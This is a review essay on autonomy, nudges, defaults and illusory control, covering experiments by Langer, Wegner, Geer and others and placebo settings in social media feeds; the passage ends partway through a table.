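# Steered and Illusory Choice: Whether the Sense of Autonomy Survives

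## Autonomy, control and choice: what the words mean

The sense of autonomy is the experience of acting by one's own will and endorsing what one does. People often have this experience, or lack it, in situations that someone else has arranged. For example, an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out, or a landlord sends out a form with the energy-saving fridge already ticked. The person who made the arrangement sometimes discloses it, but not always, and in some cases all the options lead to the same result.

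Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued about such arrangements, particularly since 2008, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, a book in favour of using them in public policy. People in this debate do not all mean the same thing by autonomy. *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy*, a review of part of the literature, reports that the work it covers has no unified definition of the word.

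### Autonomy and its neighbours

Most of the psychological research takes its idea of autonomy from self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of human motivation. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), Deci and Ryan argue that people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with other people), which must be met for psychological growth, integrity and well-being. Autonomy in this theory means volition. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe the autonomous person as "willingly engaged in activity with awareness and congruence", where congruence is roughly the fit between what someone does and what she values. The opposite is heteronomy, which *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines as regulation without self-endorsement. A woman who pays her taxes because she thinks it right acts autonomously, even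 though the law would compel her anyway, while a neighbour who pays only because he fears the fine does not. The definition doesn't require people to come up with an act themselves, so a patient who wholeheartedly follows her doctor's advice also counts as autonomous.

Control is the degree to which a person's actions affect what happens. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has almost no autonomy, but he has a great deal of control because his actions determine whether the money is taken. A passenger who has gladly boarded a ship to visit her sister has autonomy, even though she has no control over the crossing. Self-determination theorists use "controlled" in a different sense, to describe behaviour under pressure, whatever its effects.

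*Choice freedom*, a paper about consumers, describes a more awkward case from the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant picks one of three doors, each hiding a car or a goat. Making their own choice gives the contestant a sense of autonomy, but they probably feel little control as the door opens. The paper uses "control" to mean the feeling that one's choice will bring about the outcome one wants. The contestant does affect the outcome, because another door could have led to a different prize, but they don't know which door hides the car. So someone can affect events without feeling in control of them.

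Autonomy does not simply grow with the number of options either. An employee who must choose among forty pension funds but wanted none of them has many options and little volition. *Self determination*, an essay on American society, makes the stronger claim that freedom can become excessive and that people then experience it "as a kind of tyranny". But a baker's daughter may wholeheartedly take over the bakery even though it offers the only work in her village.

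The classic example for actual freedom comes from John Locke in the seventeenth century. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, enjoys the company and stays willingly, though he could not have left. If we reverse the case, the door is unlocked but the man believes it is locked, so he resents being there and feels like a prisoner although he is free to go.

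These distinctions have practical uses. *Measuring autonomy*, a report published by the British government, has separate headings for the range and quality of people's options, the decisions they make themselves or delegate, and what it calls conditioned expectations. The last is presumably there because people can learn to want only what they can get, and will then endorse a very narrow life.

### Nudges, defaults and disclosure

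Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts decisions in a predictable direction without removing options or changing incentives much. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, count fruit beside the cash register as a nudge, but not a ban on unhealthy food or a higher price for it.

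A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Michaelsen and Sunstein, in *Default Nudges From People's Experiences to Policymaking Implications*, give automatic enrolment in savings plans and in green energy as examples, and count defaults among the most effective nudges. Defaults can be very hard to notice. *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* (2021) cites governments that register citizens as organ donors from birth, so a person may live under a default for decades without seeing a form. Even people who know that someone can set a default often fail to see that it is a means of influence. The same article calls this failure "default neglect".

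Whether a nudge respects autonomy depends partly on what autonomy means. In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020) adopt a division of autonomy into freedom of choice, agency and self-constitution, which they define as the ability to realise one's own goals and aspirations. Someone who defends a default because every option is still available is making a point about freedom of choice. A critic who replies that the chooser did not know about the influence is not disputing that point, so they can both be right.

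The usual answer to the critic is disclosure, that is, a message to the chooser about the nudge. de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, distinguish four things that such a message can reveal, and collect wordings from experiments with defaults:

- *Presence*: that a nudge exists. One experiment used the sentence "Please consider that the preselected default values might have an influence on your decision."
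- *Purpose*: what the nudge is for, such as higher contributions to a climate protection fund.
- *Mechanism*: how the nudge works. Here the experimenters told participants that people often stick with an option that someone has preselected for them.
- *Source*: who set the nudge, for example a university administration that had preselected students' courses.

In practice, messages mix these kinds of information. De Ridder and colleagues' wording for the source consists mostly of instructions for changing the preselected courses, which are useful but aren't about the source. The sentence about presence also suggests an effect, without giving its direction. So "the nudge was disclosed" can mean anything from a vague warning to a full explanation, and two experiments on disclosure may have given their participants quite different information.

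"Transparency" also has a weaker meaning. In public policy it can mean only that a government would be willing to defend in public every nudge it uses. De Ridder and colleagues are stricter and require that the individual chooser be able to recognise how and why the nudge would affect the choice. A government could meet the weaker requirement by defending its nudges in a white paper, even if hardly any of the people it nudges read it.

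### Three houses

A housing office has to place a new resident in one of three houses: one by the river, one on the hill and one beside the station. The office prefers the hill house. It has at least four ways to let the resident choose.

| Arrangement | What the resident meets | What is real | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced default | A form with a tick beside the hill house, and a note that says who put it there, why, and that people tend to keep a ticked option | All three houses are available, and moving the tick changes the house | Nothing about the nudge |
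| Unannounced default | The same form without the note | All three houses are available, and moving the tick changes the house | The office's purpose and the usual effect of a tick, though the tick itself is in plain view |
| Three doors to one house | Three doors, with an invitation to open any of them | The resident does pick a door and walk through it | All the doors open into the hill house, so the office settled the result beforehand |
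| Free pick in a closed district | Three houses and no tick, inside a boundary that the office drew and the resident cannot cross | The pick decides the house | Nothing, if the resident knows about the boundary; otherwise, every house beyond it |

The two defaults differ only in what the resident knows. He can refuse the hill house under both, but without the note he may never think to do so. Disclosure is therefore a plausible remedy for a covert default, because it gives him information he can act on. If the office explained the floor plan at the three doors, he would be better informed but could not act on what he learned, and he would still end up on the hill.

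The doors offer an illusory choice, which is a choice where all the options lead to the same result or someone has settled the result beforehand. If the resident also believes that his choice of door got him the hill house, he has illusory control, the false belief that one's action affects an outcome. The game-show contestant's choice looks similar, but it does affect the outcome because those doors lead to different things.

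The resident of the closed district makes what may be called a sandboxed choice, one with real effects within limits someone else sets. He can choose any of the three houses, but the office has decided that he will not live outside the district. How much this restricts him depends on what lies outside and whether he wants it. A resident who loves the river house may never go near the boundary, and his position is then much like that of Locke's man in the locked room.

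All four arrangements are managed choices, the general term for choices in which another party arranges the options, presentation or results. They can be combined. For example, the office might put a tick on the form used inside the closed district and disclose the tick but not the boundary.

### How researchers measure the feeling

Researchers generally measure how autonomous the resident feels by asking him. In both of their articles, Wachner and colleagues took four statements from a questionnaire about physical exercise and reworded them to fit decisions. Participants rate each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the average is the autonomy score. One statement reads "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself." It is close to self-determination theory because it concerns whether the choice belongs to the person, not what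 the choice brings about.

*Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) used a longer scale, with six items rated on nine points and adapted from *Public policy for thee, but not for me* (Cornwell and Krantz, 2014). Participants in that earlier paper reported how much control they had felt, how deliberate, voluntary and willful their actions had felt, how much the actions had belonged to them, and how responsible they had felt for their answers. Cornwell and Krantz had adapted the items from work by Daniel Wegner and colleagues on people who experience control over someone else's movements. The scale thus has its origins in research on mistaken feelings of control, which matters when interpreting a high score.

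It also mixes control with volition. Suppose one resident gives 9 for "voluntary", 1 for "control" and 7 for each of the other four items, while a second gives 1 for "voluntary", 9 for "control" and 7 for the rest. Both average about 6.3, even though the first resembles the willing passenger on the ship and the second resembles the clerk at the safe.

Other questions concern pressure from outside. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen published four items for research on persuasive messages and reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom one believes is threatened or lost. Readers rate whether a message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make the decision for them, tried to manipulate them, and tried to pressure them. Michaelsen and colleagues applied these items to the format of a choice and asked separately whether participants objected to it. The separate question matters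 because a resident can see that the office wants him on the hill and not mind.

None of these scales can establish that a person was free or had any effect. If the resident at the three doors fills them in before he learns the floor plan, he may strongly agree that his choice expressed himself and report a great deal of control. His answers would describe his feelings accurately, even though he had no control over the house. Wachner and colleagues state that actual autonomy differs from the sense of it, and they set out to study only what people expect to feel. What people expect to feel is also distinct from what they do feel once they have chosen, so ratings of an imagined nudge and of a real one cannot substitute for each other.

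A high score can also have several causes. Under the unannounced default, the resident may have overlooked the tick, noticed it and approved, or wanted the hill house from the start. Researchers need other questions to tell these apart, such as Wachner and colleagues' question about what had been special about the way the choice was presented. Cornwell and Krantz review evidence of a general bias in which people think they are less susceptible to outside influence than others are. Someone with that conviction may report a strong sense of agency almost regardless of what the experimenter does.

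Timing also limits what the ratings can show. Participants usually give them right after a small decision, in an online study that lasts about five minutes, so the ratings do not show how the resident would feel after a year on the hill, or on the day he found out about the doors. Even if a scale measured felt autonomy perfectly, we could not use it to decide whether felt autonomy is enough.

That question becomes urgent with an AI custodian, a hypothetical AI system that protects people while holding power over the important decisions. It could offer people any of the four arrangements, for houses and for other things. The evidence for judging how people would react comes from cases where experimenters, employers and governments have steered people, usually in much smaller matters.

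## How people come to believe that they are in control

The resident at the three doors may go to bed in the hill house believing that he got it by choosing well. Psychologists who study beliefs like his need to know how much control a person really has, so that they can compare it with what the person reports. The standard measure is a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

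Suppose a lamp comes on in 90% of the rounds in which a woman presses a button and in 10% of the rounds in which she doesn't. The difference, ΔP, is 0.8, which means she has a great deal of control. If ΔP were 1, she could decide every time whether the lamp comes on, and if it were 0, pressing would make no difference. A negative ΔP means that pressing makes the lamp less likely to come on, so she still has control, because she can leave the button alone when she wants light.

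Now suppose the lamp comes on often, whether or not she presses the button. Over forty rounds, she presses twenty times and gets light fifteen times. The lamp also comes on in fifteen of the twenty rounds without a press. ΔP is 15/20 − 15/20, or zero, yet she has seen the lamp light up after a press fifteen times. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience* describes a version with two keys, in which participants try to make happy faces appear on a screen. People report some control if a happy face follows 75% of presses on each key, but little or none if it follows only 25%. Here ΔP is the difference between the two keys' rates, which is zero in both cases, so the reports seem to follow how often people get what they want.

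The three doors are an extreme case by this measure. Every door leads to the hill house, so ΔP is zero, but a resident who hoped for the hill house is certain to get it.

### Games of chance that look like games of skill

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) introduced the term and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". In a game of skill, it helps to choose well, know the materials, get involved and face a weak opponent. Ellen Langer predicted that adding these features to games of chance, where none of them helps, would make people too confident.

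She began with competition. Participants drew cards against an opponent who behaved either confidently or nervously, and the higher card won. The entry *Illusion of control* in an online guide to behavioural economics reports that participants bet almost 50% more against the nervous opponent, even though the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, which was about choosing. Office workers could buy a one-dollar lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card. The experimenter gave another twenty-six people cards that matched the ones picked by the first group. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The people who had chosen their card asked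 for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

To test involvement, Langer let some ticket holders learn their three numbers over successive days and others all at once. She then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. To test familiarity, her fourth factor, she used tickets that carried either ordinary letters or strange symbols.

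But a price or a refusal is only indirect evidence of what someone believes about the odds. A man may ask nine dollars for a card because he likes the player on it, or because he dreads giving up a ticket and then watching it win. Bar-Hillel and Neter tested the second explanation by giving students lottery tickets and offering them another ticket plus a little money in exchange. Fewer than half agreed, whereas over 90% accepted the same offer for a pen. Further experiments ruled out the possibility that students overrated their own tickets' chances, and Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that they were avoiding regret.

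The effect of choosing has also been hard to reproduce. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) reports that Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber tried four times in 1995 and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran a much larger test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. In one of their lotteries, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. Choosers also didn't bet more. When the experimenters gave the numbers different odds, so that choosing helped, choosers bet more (25 cents against 20), which suggests that the measure was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

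In their experiment closest to the three doors, Klusowski and colleagues showed laboratory participants four identical-looking chocolates and told them the flavours might differ, although all four were plain dark chocolate. Some participants picked one and others received one at random. The choosers rated their expected satisfaction at 6.03 on a nine-point scale and the others at 5.94, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another group could either choose a chocolate or receive a random one, and 69% preferred the random one.

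Choosing seemed to make people more confident of winning when a prize lay in one of several boxes. With three boxes, people who chose a box put their probability of winning at 35.6% on average, and people given one at random put it at 32.1%. To find out why, Klusowski and colleagues asked some participants for their estimates before anyone had a box. A third of these participants in one experiment and a quarter in another already thought that some boxes were likelier to win, even though the instructions said that all the boxes had the same chance. Someone who thinks the middle box is likelier to win will choose it if he can, and will then rate his chances higher because of a belief he held before choosing.

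Clark and Wohl find this convincing but doubt that it refutes Langer. Lottery players pick a daughter's birthday because they think of it as a special number, so for them too the belief guides the choice. Langer treated choice as only one of several features that make chance look like skill, and Klusowski and colleagues did not test the others. Some slot machines, for example, had a button for stopping the reels, although the machine determined the result when the reels began to spin. Clark and Wohl write that many gamblers who won after pressing it felt strongly that they had caused the win. Pressing the button involves the player in a way that taking a chocolate does not. Still, the evidence that merely choosing among identical options makes people feel in control is now weak.

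### The button and the light

In experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, students chose in each round whether to press a button, then saw whether a light came on. At the end, each student estimated how much control the button had given them over the light. The experimenters had set the probability of the light coming on with and without a press, so they could compare each estimate with the actual degree of control, measured as the difference between the two probabilities (ΔP).

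The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic* recounts research in which psychologists concluded that depressed students judged their control over a light well, while students who were not depressed overestimated it. The overestimates appeared when the light came on often whatever the student did, and were small or absent when it seldom came on. The idea that depressed people see their situation more accurately became known as depressive realism, and many people accepted it for forty years.

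*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with about 250 online workers and 134 undergraduates. The preregistered study asked for estimates of control during the task as well as at the end. It found no relation between symptoms of depression and illusory control, so the best-known part of the 1979 finding has not held up.

The claim that frequent outcomes create an illusion of control is better supported, and other researchers now use frequent outcomes to induce the illusion deliberately. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade and when others outperform us* reports an experiment in which participants did a task with either frequent or infrequent outcomes and then entered a costly competition. Those who had seen frequent outcomes predicted that they would have 4.6 percentage points more control than their opponents, while the rest expected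 almost no difference. The frequent-outcome group also stayed in the competition longer. However, their ratings of control did not explain why they stayed, so persistence alone is poor evidence that people believe they are in control.

It is less clear whether the timing of the successes matters. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* counts four experiments in which people felt most in control after a run that started well and got worse, and one in which they felt most in control after a run that improved.

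### Intention, connection and the feeling of having done it

People rarely calculate ΔP. Thompson, in *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy*, proposes that they instead use a shortcut she calls the control heuristic. A later article, *Illusions of Control*, gives the heuristic's two parts as intentionality and connection to the outcome. People conclude that they had control if they were trying to bring the outcome about and can see a link between what they did and what happened.

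The heuristic often works, because people who do have control usually intend the result and can see the link. It fails with the lamp that comes on 75% of the time. The woman presses because she wants light, and light follows most of her presses, so she sees a connection. She could correct her mistake by considering the rounds in which she didn't press, but the heuristic ignores them. It can also lead people to underestimate their control. If she had wanted the lamp to stay dark, but her pressing had kept turning it on, she might not have noticed that she was causing it, because she didn't intend it.

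Thompson's account fits Langer's work fairly well. Someone who follows his lottery numbers for three days has more time to want the win and more occasions to connect himself with it. The heuristic also explains why a focus on success and a strong need for the outcome encourage the illusion of control, since both keep the intention in mind.

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley ask about an earlier step. Before someone can believe that his action caused an outcome, he normally has to feel that he performed the action. In their view this feeling is also an inference. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people feel they have willed an act when three conditions hold:

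- *Priority*: a thought about the act comes shortly before it. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the longest useful interval is somewhere between three and thirty seconds.
- *Consistency*: the thought fits the act.
- *Exclusivity*: the person sees no other likely cause.

They illustrate this with a tree on a windless day. A man looks at a branch, thinks it is about to move, and it moves. If this happens again, he will begin to feel that he is moving it. The feeling would not arise if the branch moved before he thought of it, if a nearby chicken fell over instead, or if he saw a lumberjack shaking the trunk.

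Wegner and Wheatley tested priority in an experiment they called I Spy. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor together over a picture of about fifty small objects. About every thirty seconds, the student heard music through headphones as a signal to stop the cursor. The student also heard words, some of which named objects in the picture, such as "swan". After each stop, the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

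On four occasions, the accomplice had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object. The student heard that object's name thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Students gave these forced stops an average score of 52, although the accomplice had made them. The score was higher when the name came five seconds or one second before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after, as priority predicts. When the accomplice left the student free to decide, the average was 56.

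The result is striking but is based on limited data. The accomplice could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students gave a usable score at each interval, and the effect of timing barely reached statistical significance. The meaning of a score of 52 is also unclear. The students were moving the board along with someone else, so they may have been reporting a share in a joint movement. Even the free stops scored only 56, which suggests that students were unsure throughout about who was doing what.

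Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing an object's name was enough to make students move the cursor towards it. On free stops, the cursor landed 7.60 centimetres from an object the student had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from one the student had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the students probably did not help to make the forced stops.

*Everyday magical powers* (2006) extends the idea to events that participants could not have caused. People who had been led to think badly of someone were more likely to believe they had harmed him with a voodoo hex. Spectators who had pictured a basketball player succeeding were more likely to feel they had influenced his shots. These studies support priority and consistency, though with a different task and measure from I Spy.

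Under the principle of exclusivity, people can lose the feeling of authorship over actions they caused when someone else seems to be a possible cause. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students pressed "yes" and "no" keys while another person's fingers rested on theirs. The students believed that she also heard the questions and that they were reading her muscle movements, but she heard nothing. They answered 87% correctly from their own knowledge, yet gave her 37% of the credit.

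The two accounts apply to different parts of the resident's story. Wegner and Wheatley's account explains why he feels, correctly, that he picked the door. The control heuristic better explains his illusion of control over the house, because he wanted a house, opened a door and found one behind it. If he saw an official moving the houses behind the doors, he would have a rival explanation and would probably give himself less credit.

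### When people have more control than they think

Experiments on the illusion of control usually put people in situations where they have no control. This is a problem because participants can then only estimate their control correctly or overestimate it.

In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) included situations in which people did have control. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the experimenters varied how often clicking worked. Collins reports the results in the essay *The illusion of the illusion of control*. When clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, people thought they had more control than they did. At 85% they thought they had less, and at 100% they were accurate.

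Gino and colleagues attribute the pattern to errors in how people estimate their control. Suppose everyone misjudges it by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, half of them upwards and half downwards. If the true level is 0, half say 20 and the rest say 0, because they can go no lower, so the average is 10. If the true level is 85, half say 65 and the rest say 100, the highest possible answer, so the average is 82.5. Ordinary error therefore produces what looks like an illusion of control at the bottom of the scale and an underestimate near the top, even if nobody wishes to feel powerful. The explanation also fits people's accuracy at 100%, since a click that works every time is hard to misjudge.

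These data warrant some caution because Harvard University later found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her co-authors have since set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in their joint papers came from and has a table for this paper. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the data, but the finding about high control would be more secure if an independent team replicated it.

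If this account is right, people can have real control without feeling in control. A resident whose housing office grants 85% of his requests may well underrate his influence, because the refusals make it harder to see the link between his requests and what the office does.

### Keeping up a false control

Helena Matute's *Illusion of Control* examines why people do not notice that their actions have no effect. All her participants received outcomes that did not depend on their actions. She told some to obtain the outcome, and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control was possible. The second group tended to recognise that they had no control, while the first came to believe they had some.

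Her explanation follows from the formula. Someone who wants the outcome acts at almost every opportunity, so he seldom learns what happens when he does nothing. In forty rounds he might press thirty-eight times, which leaves only two rounds for estimating how likely the outcome is when he doesn't press. The scientist presses in about half the rounds, so he can compare how often the outcome occurs with and without pressing.

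Suppose the housing office puts a button in the resident's hall and tells him that it calls the caretaker, who in fact makes his rounds on a fixed schedule. The resident presses it when he wants the caretaker, so his intention comes just before the act. The office has to make sure that the caretaker turns up often and fairly soon after most presses. It also has to hide the schedule, because the resident would otherwise see another cause for the visits. Giving him three identical buttons to choose from would probably add little to his sense of control.

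The resident will probably lose the belief if he finds the schedule, or if the caretaker starts to come rarely or long after a button press. He could also discover the truth by leaving the button alone for a week, but he has little reason to try this while the caretaker keeps coming.

He cannot run such a test at the three doors, because he goes through only one door, once, and never sees what was behind the others. A magician's forced choice goes unnoticed for the same reason. To learn that a different door would also have led to the hill, he would have to talk to a neighbour who had opened one and was living there too.

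## What controls that do nothing do for stress and satisfaction

The button in the resident's hall doesn't bring the caretaker, but pressing it might still make the wait easier. Psychologists have tested this idea by giving people false control over something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and measuring their stress. Computer scientists have since tested social media feed settings that do nothing, measuring users' satisfaction instead. The early results suggested that false control helps, but the later ones are much more mixed.

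### Shorter shocks and a dead dial

James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel published the classic experiment in 1970 as *Reduction of Stress in Humans Through Nonveridical Perceived Control of Aversive Stimulation* ("nonveridical" means false). Forty men first received six-second shocks and had to react quickly when each one began. The experimenters then told half the men that they could shorten the next shocks by reacting faster, and told the other half only that the next shocks would be shorter. Every shock in the second round lasted three seconds, regardless of how fast the men reacted.

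The men who believed their speed shortened the shocks showed smaller skin-conductance responses. Sweating causes these brief changes in how well the skin carries an electric current, and psychologists use them as a sign of arousal. Since both groups received the same shocks, the obvious explanation for the difference is the belief. The belief was easy to hold because a man who tried to shorten a shock did get a shorter one.

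The experiment's main weakness as evidence for dummy buttons is that the shocks really did get shorter for everyone. If they had stayed at six seconds, the participants who believed they had control would have had to conclude that they were too slow or that the experimenters had lied, and either thought might have been worse than having no control. The experiment also lasted only one session, and measuring a man's sweat doesn't show whether he felt he was acting by his own will.

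Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989), in *The influence of an illusion of control on panic attacks*, had twenty patients with panic disorder breathe air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for fifteen minutes. Breathing this air can trigger the sudden attacks of intense fear that these patients suffer. Each patient had a dial attached to the chair, and the experimenters told all of them that they could turn it to reduce the carbon dioxide when a light in front of them was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial did nothing, so both groups breathed the full mixture throughout.

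The patients who saw no light did worse on all six measures. They reported more panic symptoms, more intense symptoms, more anxiety and more catastrophic thoughts. They also said the experience was more like their natural attacks, and they were more likely to report having had an attack.

It's less clear which group the light affected. The patients whose light stayed off had heard about a dial that might help them, then sat beside it for fifteen minutes without permission to use it. The groups may have differed because these patients panicked when the experimenters seemed to withhold relief, rather than because the others stayed calm thinking they had it. The study had no third group without a dial, which would have helped to settle this.

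Later researchers included such a comparison and did not find the effect. They showed each of 37 panic patients and 16 healthy people one of three videotapes, chosen at random. One tape gave basic instructions, one reassured viewers that the procedure was safe, and one explained how to use a dial. Everyone then breathed air with 5% carbon dioxide for twenty minutes and, after a rest, air with 7% for another twenty. Raters who did not know which tape each person had seen judged whether the person had panicked. The rate of panic did not differ reliably between the three groups. The reassuring tape made people feel less breathless at the lower concentration, but the dial tape had no clear benefit.

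This dial worked, so the study did not repeat the 1989 experiment exactly. That arguably makes the result stronger evidence against dummy dials, since a patient who turned this one would have breathed less carbon dioxide. But the study was small, and the researchers calculated that it had only about a 53% chance of detecting a difference of the size they expected. Together, the two studies leave open whether false control prevents panic.

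### The switch that nobody presses

David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise in experiments they described in *Urban Stress* (1972). *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) explains that people adapted quickly to noise they could neither predict nor control. The noise disturbed their skin responses and performance only briefly while it lasted. Glass and Singer therefore also looked for harmful effects after the noise had stopped.

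In the best-known version, some participants had a switch that could stop the noise. According to a popular retelling in Squash Magazine's *Will's World Control* (2011), the participants without a switch worked more slowly and made more mistakes, even though almost nobody who had one pressed it. A column in a sports magazine is weak evidence for a detail like that. The general finding has better support, because later experiments with noise, electric shocks and bureaucratic frustration also found that people given more control or more warning performed better afterwards.

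An unused control need not be an illusion, so the unpressed switch does not prove that an illusion of control is enough, though writers often cite it as proof. Suppose the resident's neighbour practises the trumpet every evening, and the housing office has given the resident the number of a porter who will stop it. The resident never calls, so in a sense he decides each evening to put up with the trumpet. He is right to think he could have silence, and he has just as much control as he would if he called every night.

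Now suppose the number is disconnected. His evenings and his peace of mind will be the same as before until the night he can't stand it any more and picks up the phone. A false control can therefore be as good as a real one until he needs it. The experiments in which people didn't press the switch can't show that it would still comfort him after he had tried it.

*Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding* (Telch, Silverman and Schmidt, 1996) tested the effect of having a control that does nothing. The researchers gave 72 students 450 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in four cups of coffee. Half the students also got a supposed antidote and a glass of water, but were asked to try hard not to take the antidote. The others were told that the effects would probably last several hours whatever they did. No one took the antidote.

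Half of the students were selected because they were especially afraid of bodily signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart, and the other half because they had very little of this fear. The table gives their average scores for panic symptoms 75 minutes after the caffeine. Higher scores mean more or stronger symptoms.

| Students | With the antidote | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid of signs of anxiety | 3.6 | 9.1 |
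| Not afraid of them | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The antidote seems to have helped only the fearful students, as Telch and colleagues had predicted. But their test of whether it helped fearful students more than the others fell just short of statistical significance, so this part of the result is tentative. The antidote didn't prevent full panic attacks. Only three students had one, and two of them had the antidote beside them.

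The instructions also gave the two groups different expectations. Students without the antidote had just learned that they might feel dreadful until the evening, which students with it had no reason to expect. This bad news may have caused some of the difference in symptoms.

### Control or just knowing what will happen

Someone who can end a noise usually also knows when it will end. If she is calmer than people who can't end it, the reason might be her knowledge rather than her control. This is a serious objection because people prefer a predictable shock to an unpredictable one and find it less frightening, even if they can't avoid or shorten it.

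Two years after the shock experiment, Geer and Maisel (1972), in *Evaluating the effects of the prediction-control confound*, tried to separate the effects of control from those of prediction. Miller (1979) reviewed the research in *Controllability and Human Stress* and concluded that people with control were less aroused than people without it, even when both could predict events equally well. This seemed to be true even when people had control but did not use it. Miller also found some evidence that unpleasant events hurt less when people can control them, but noted weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the data.

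Baker and Stephenson (2000), in *Prediction and control as determinants of behavioural uncertainty*, divided 56 people into four groups, who all did a reaction-time task with bursts of unpleasant noise. The groups differed in whether people could predict when the noise would come and whether they could control how long it lasted through their performance. Heart rate rose less in people who could predict the noise or control it. Prediction and control seemed to work independently, and at different points in the sequence of events. Neither improved performance on the task.

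So predictability matters, but it doesn't fully explain the benefit of control. It explains the 1970 result especially poorly. The men in the comparison group knew that the shocks would be shorter. If anything, they could be more certain of this than the men who believed they had control, who thought the length of each shock depended on how fast they reacted.

Miller proposes a different explanation, the minimax hypothesis. When people have control, they think relief comes from their own response, which they can rely on next time, so they can be confident that things will never get worse than they are willing to bear. If relief comes from somewhere else, it may not come when they need it.

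This fits the unpressed switch well, since a limit on the noise is reassuring even if the noise never reaches it. It also explains how a false control could help, because the person only has to believe in the guarantee. But it suggests the comfort would be fragile. A resident who calls the porter and gets no answer loses his guarantee just when the trumpet is at its worst.

Success is harder to rule out than predictability. In a more recent study, *Sense of control buffers against stress*, people pressed a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. Everyone had real control, but the experimenters varied the difficulty. In the part that tested later stress, with 295 participants, a greater sense of control during the task made people less stressed by what came next. According to the journal's assessment of the study, the design confounded control with the rate of reward. People who felt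 more in control of the wheel also won more often, and winning, rather than control, may have cheered them up. The men in the 1970 experiment could likewise have seen each three-second shock as a success.

The results also depend on what is measured. Weinstein, Quigley and Mordkoff (2002), in *Influence of control and physical effort on cardiovascular reactivity*, note that most studies comparing people with and without control, typically over something unpleasant, found stronger heart and blood vessel reactions in those *with* control. Baker and Stephenson found the opposite, probably because many of these other experiments required people with control to keep working to exercise it, which can be a strain. An unused switch takes no effort, so it may be more restful than one a person has to operate all day.

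Averill (1983), looking back on his review from ten years earlier, was similarly cautious. He distinguished three kinds of control: direct action on a situation, mental control such as making sense of it, and a choice between courses of action. Each sometimes reduced stress, sometimes increased it and sometimes made no difference. A housing office therefore can't assume that every kind of control, real or false, will calm a resident.

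### Sliders that shuffle the feed

False controls are easy to build into software because users often can't check whether a setting works. Someone who asks a social media platform for more gardening posts may see three the next day, but he doesn't know how many he would have seen anyway.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, interviewed users and ran an online experiment with an artificial feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. Controls that didn't work raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed was not what users had expected, they often blamed themselves. However, the existing settings on people's real accounts did little for their satisfaction, and many preferred improvised solutions such as scrolling quickly.

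Seven years later, a team that included three of the original researchers tried again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). In their main experiment, 762 American adults each browsed a feed of Twitter posts for sixty seconds. Some had a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be. The working slider showed posts with a different level of popularity at each of its seven positions. The dummy slider showed posts that had been randomly divided into seven equal groups, one for each position.

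Hsu and colleagues included other groups to test four explanations for why a dummy control might please people. One group's only control was a nearly pointless button that swapped the first two threads in the feed.

| Possible reason for greater satisfaction | Who should be more satisfied | Result of the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | People who use it | Probably slightly more satisfied |
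| People enjoy clicking on things | People who press the swap button | No clear benefit |
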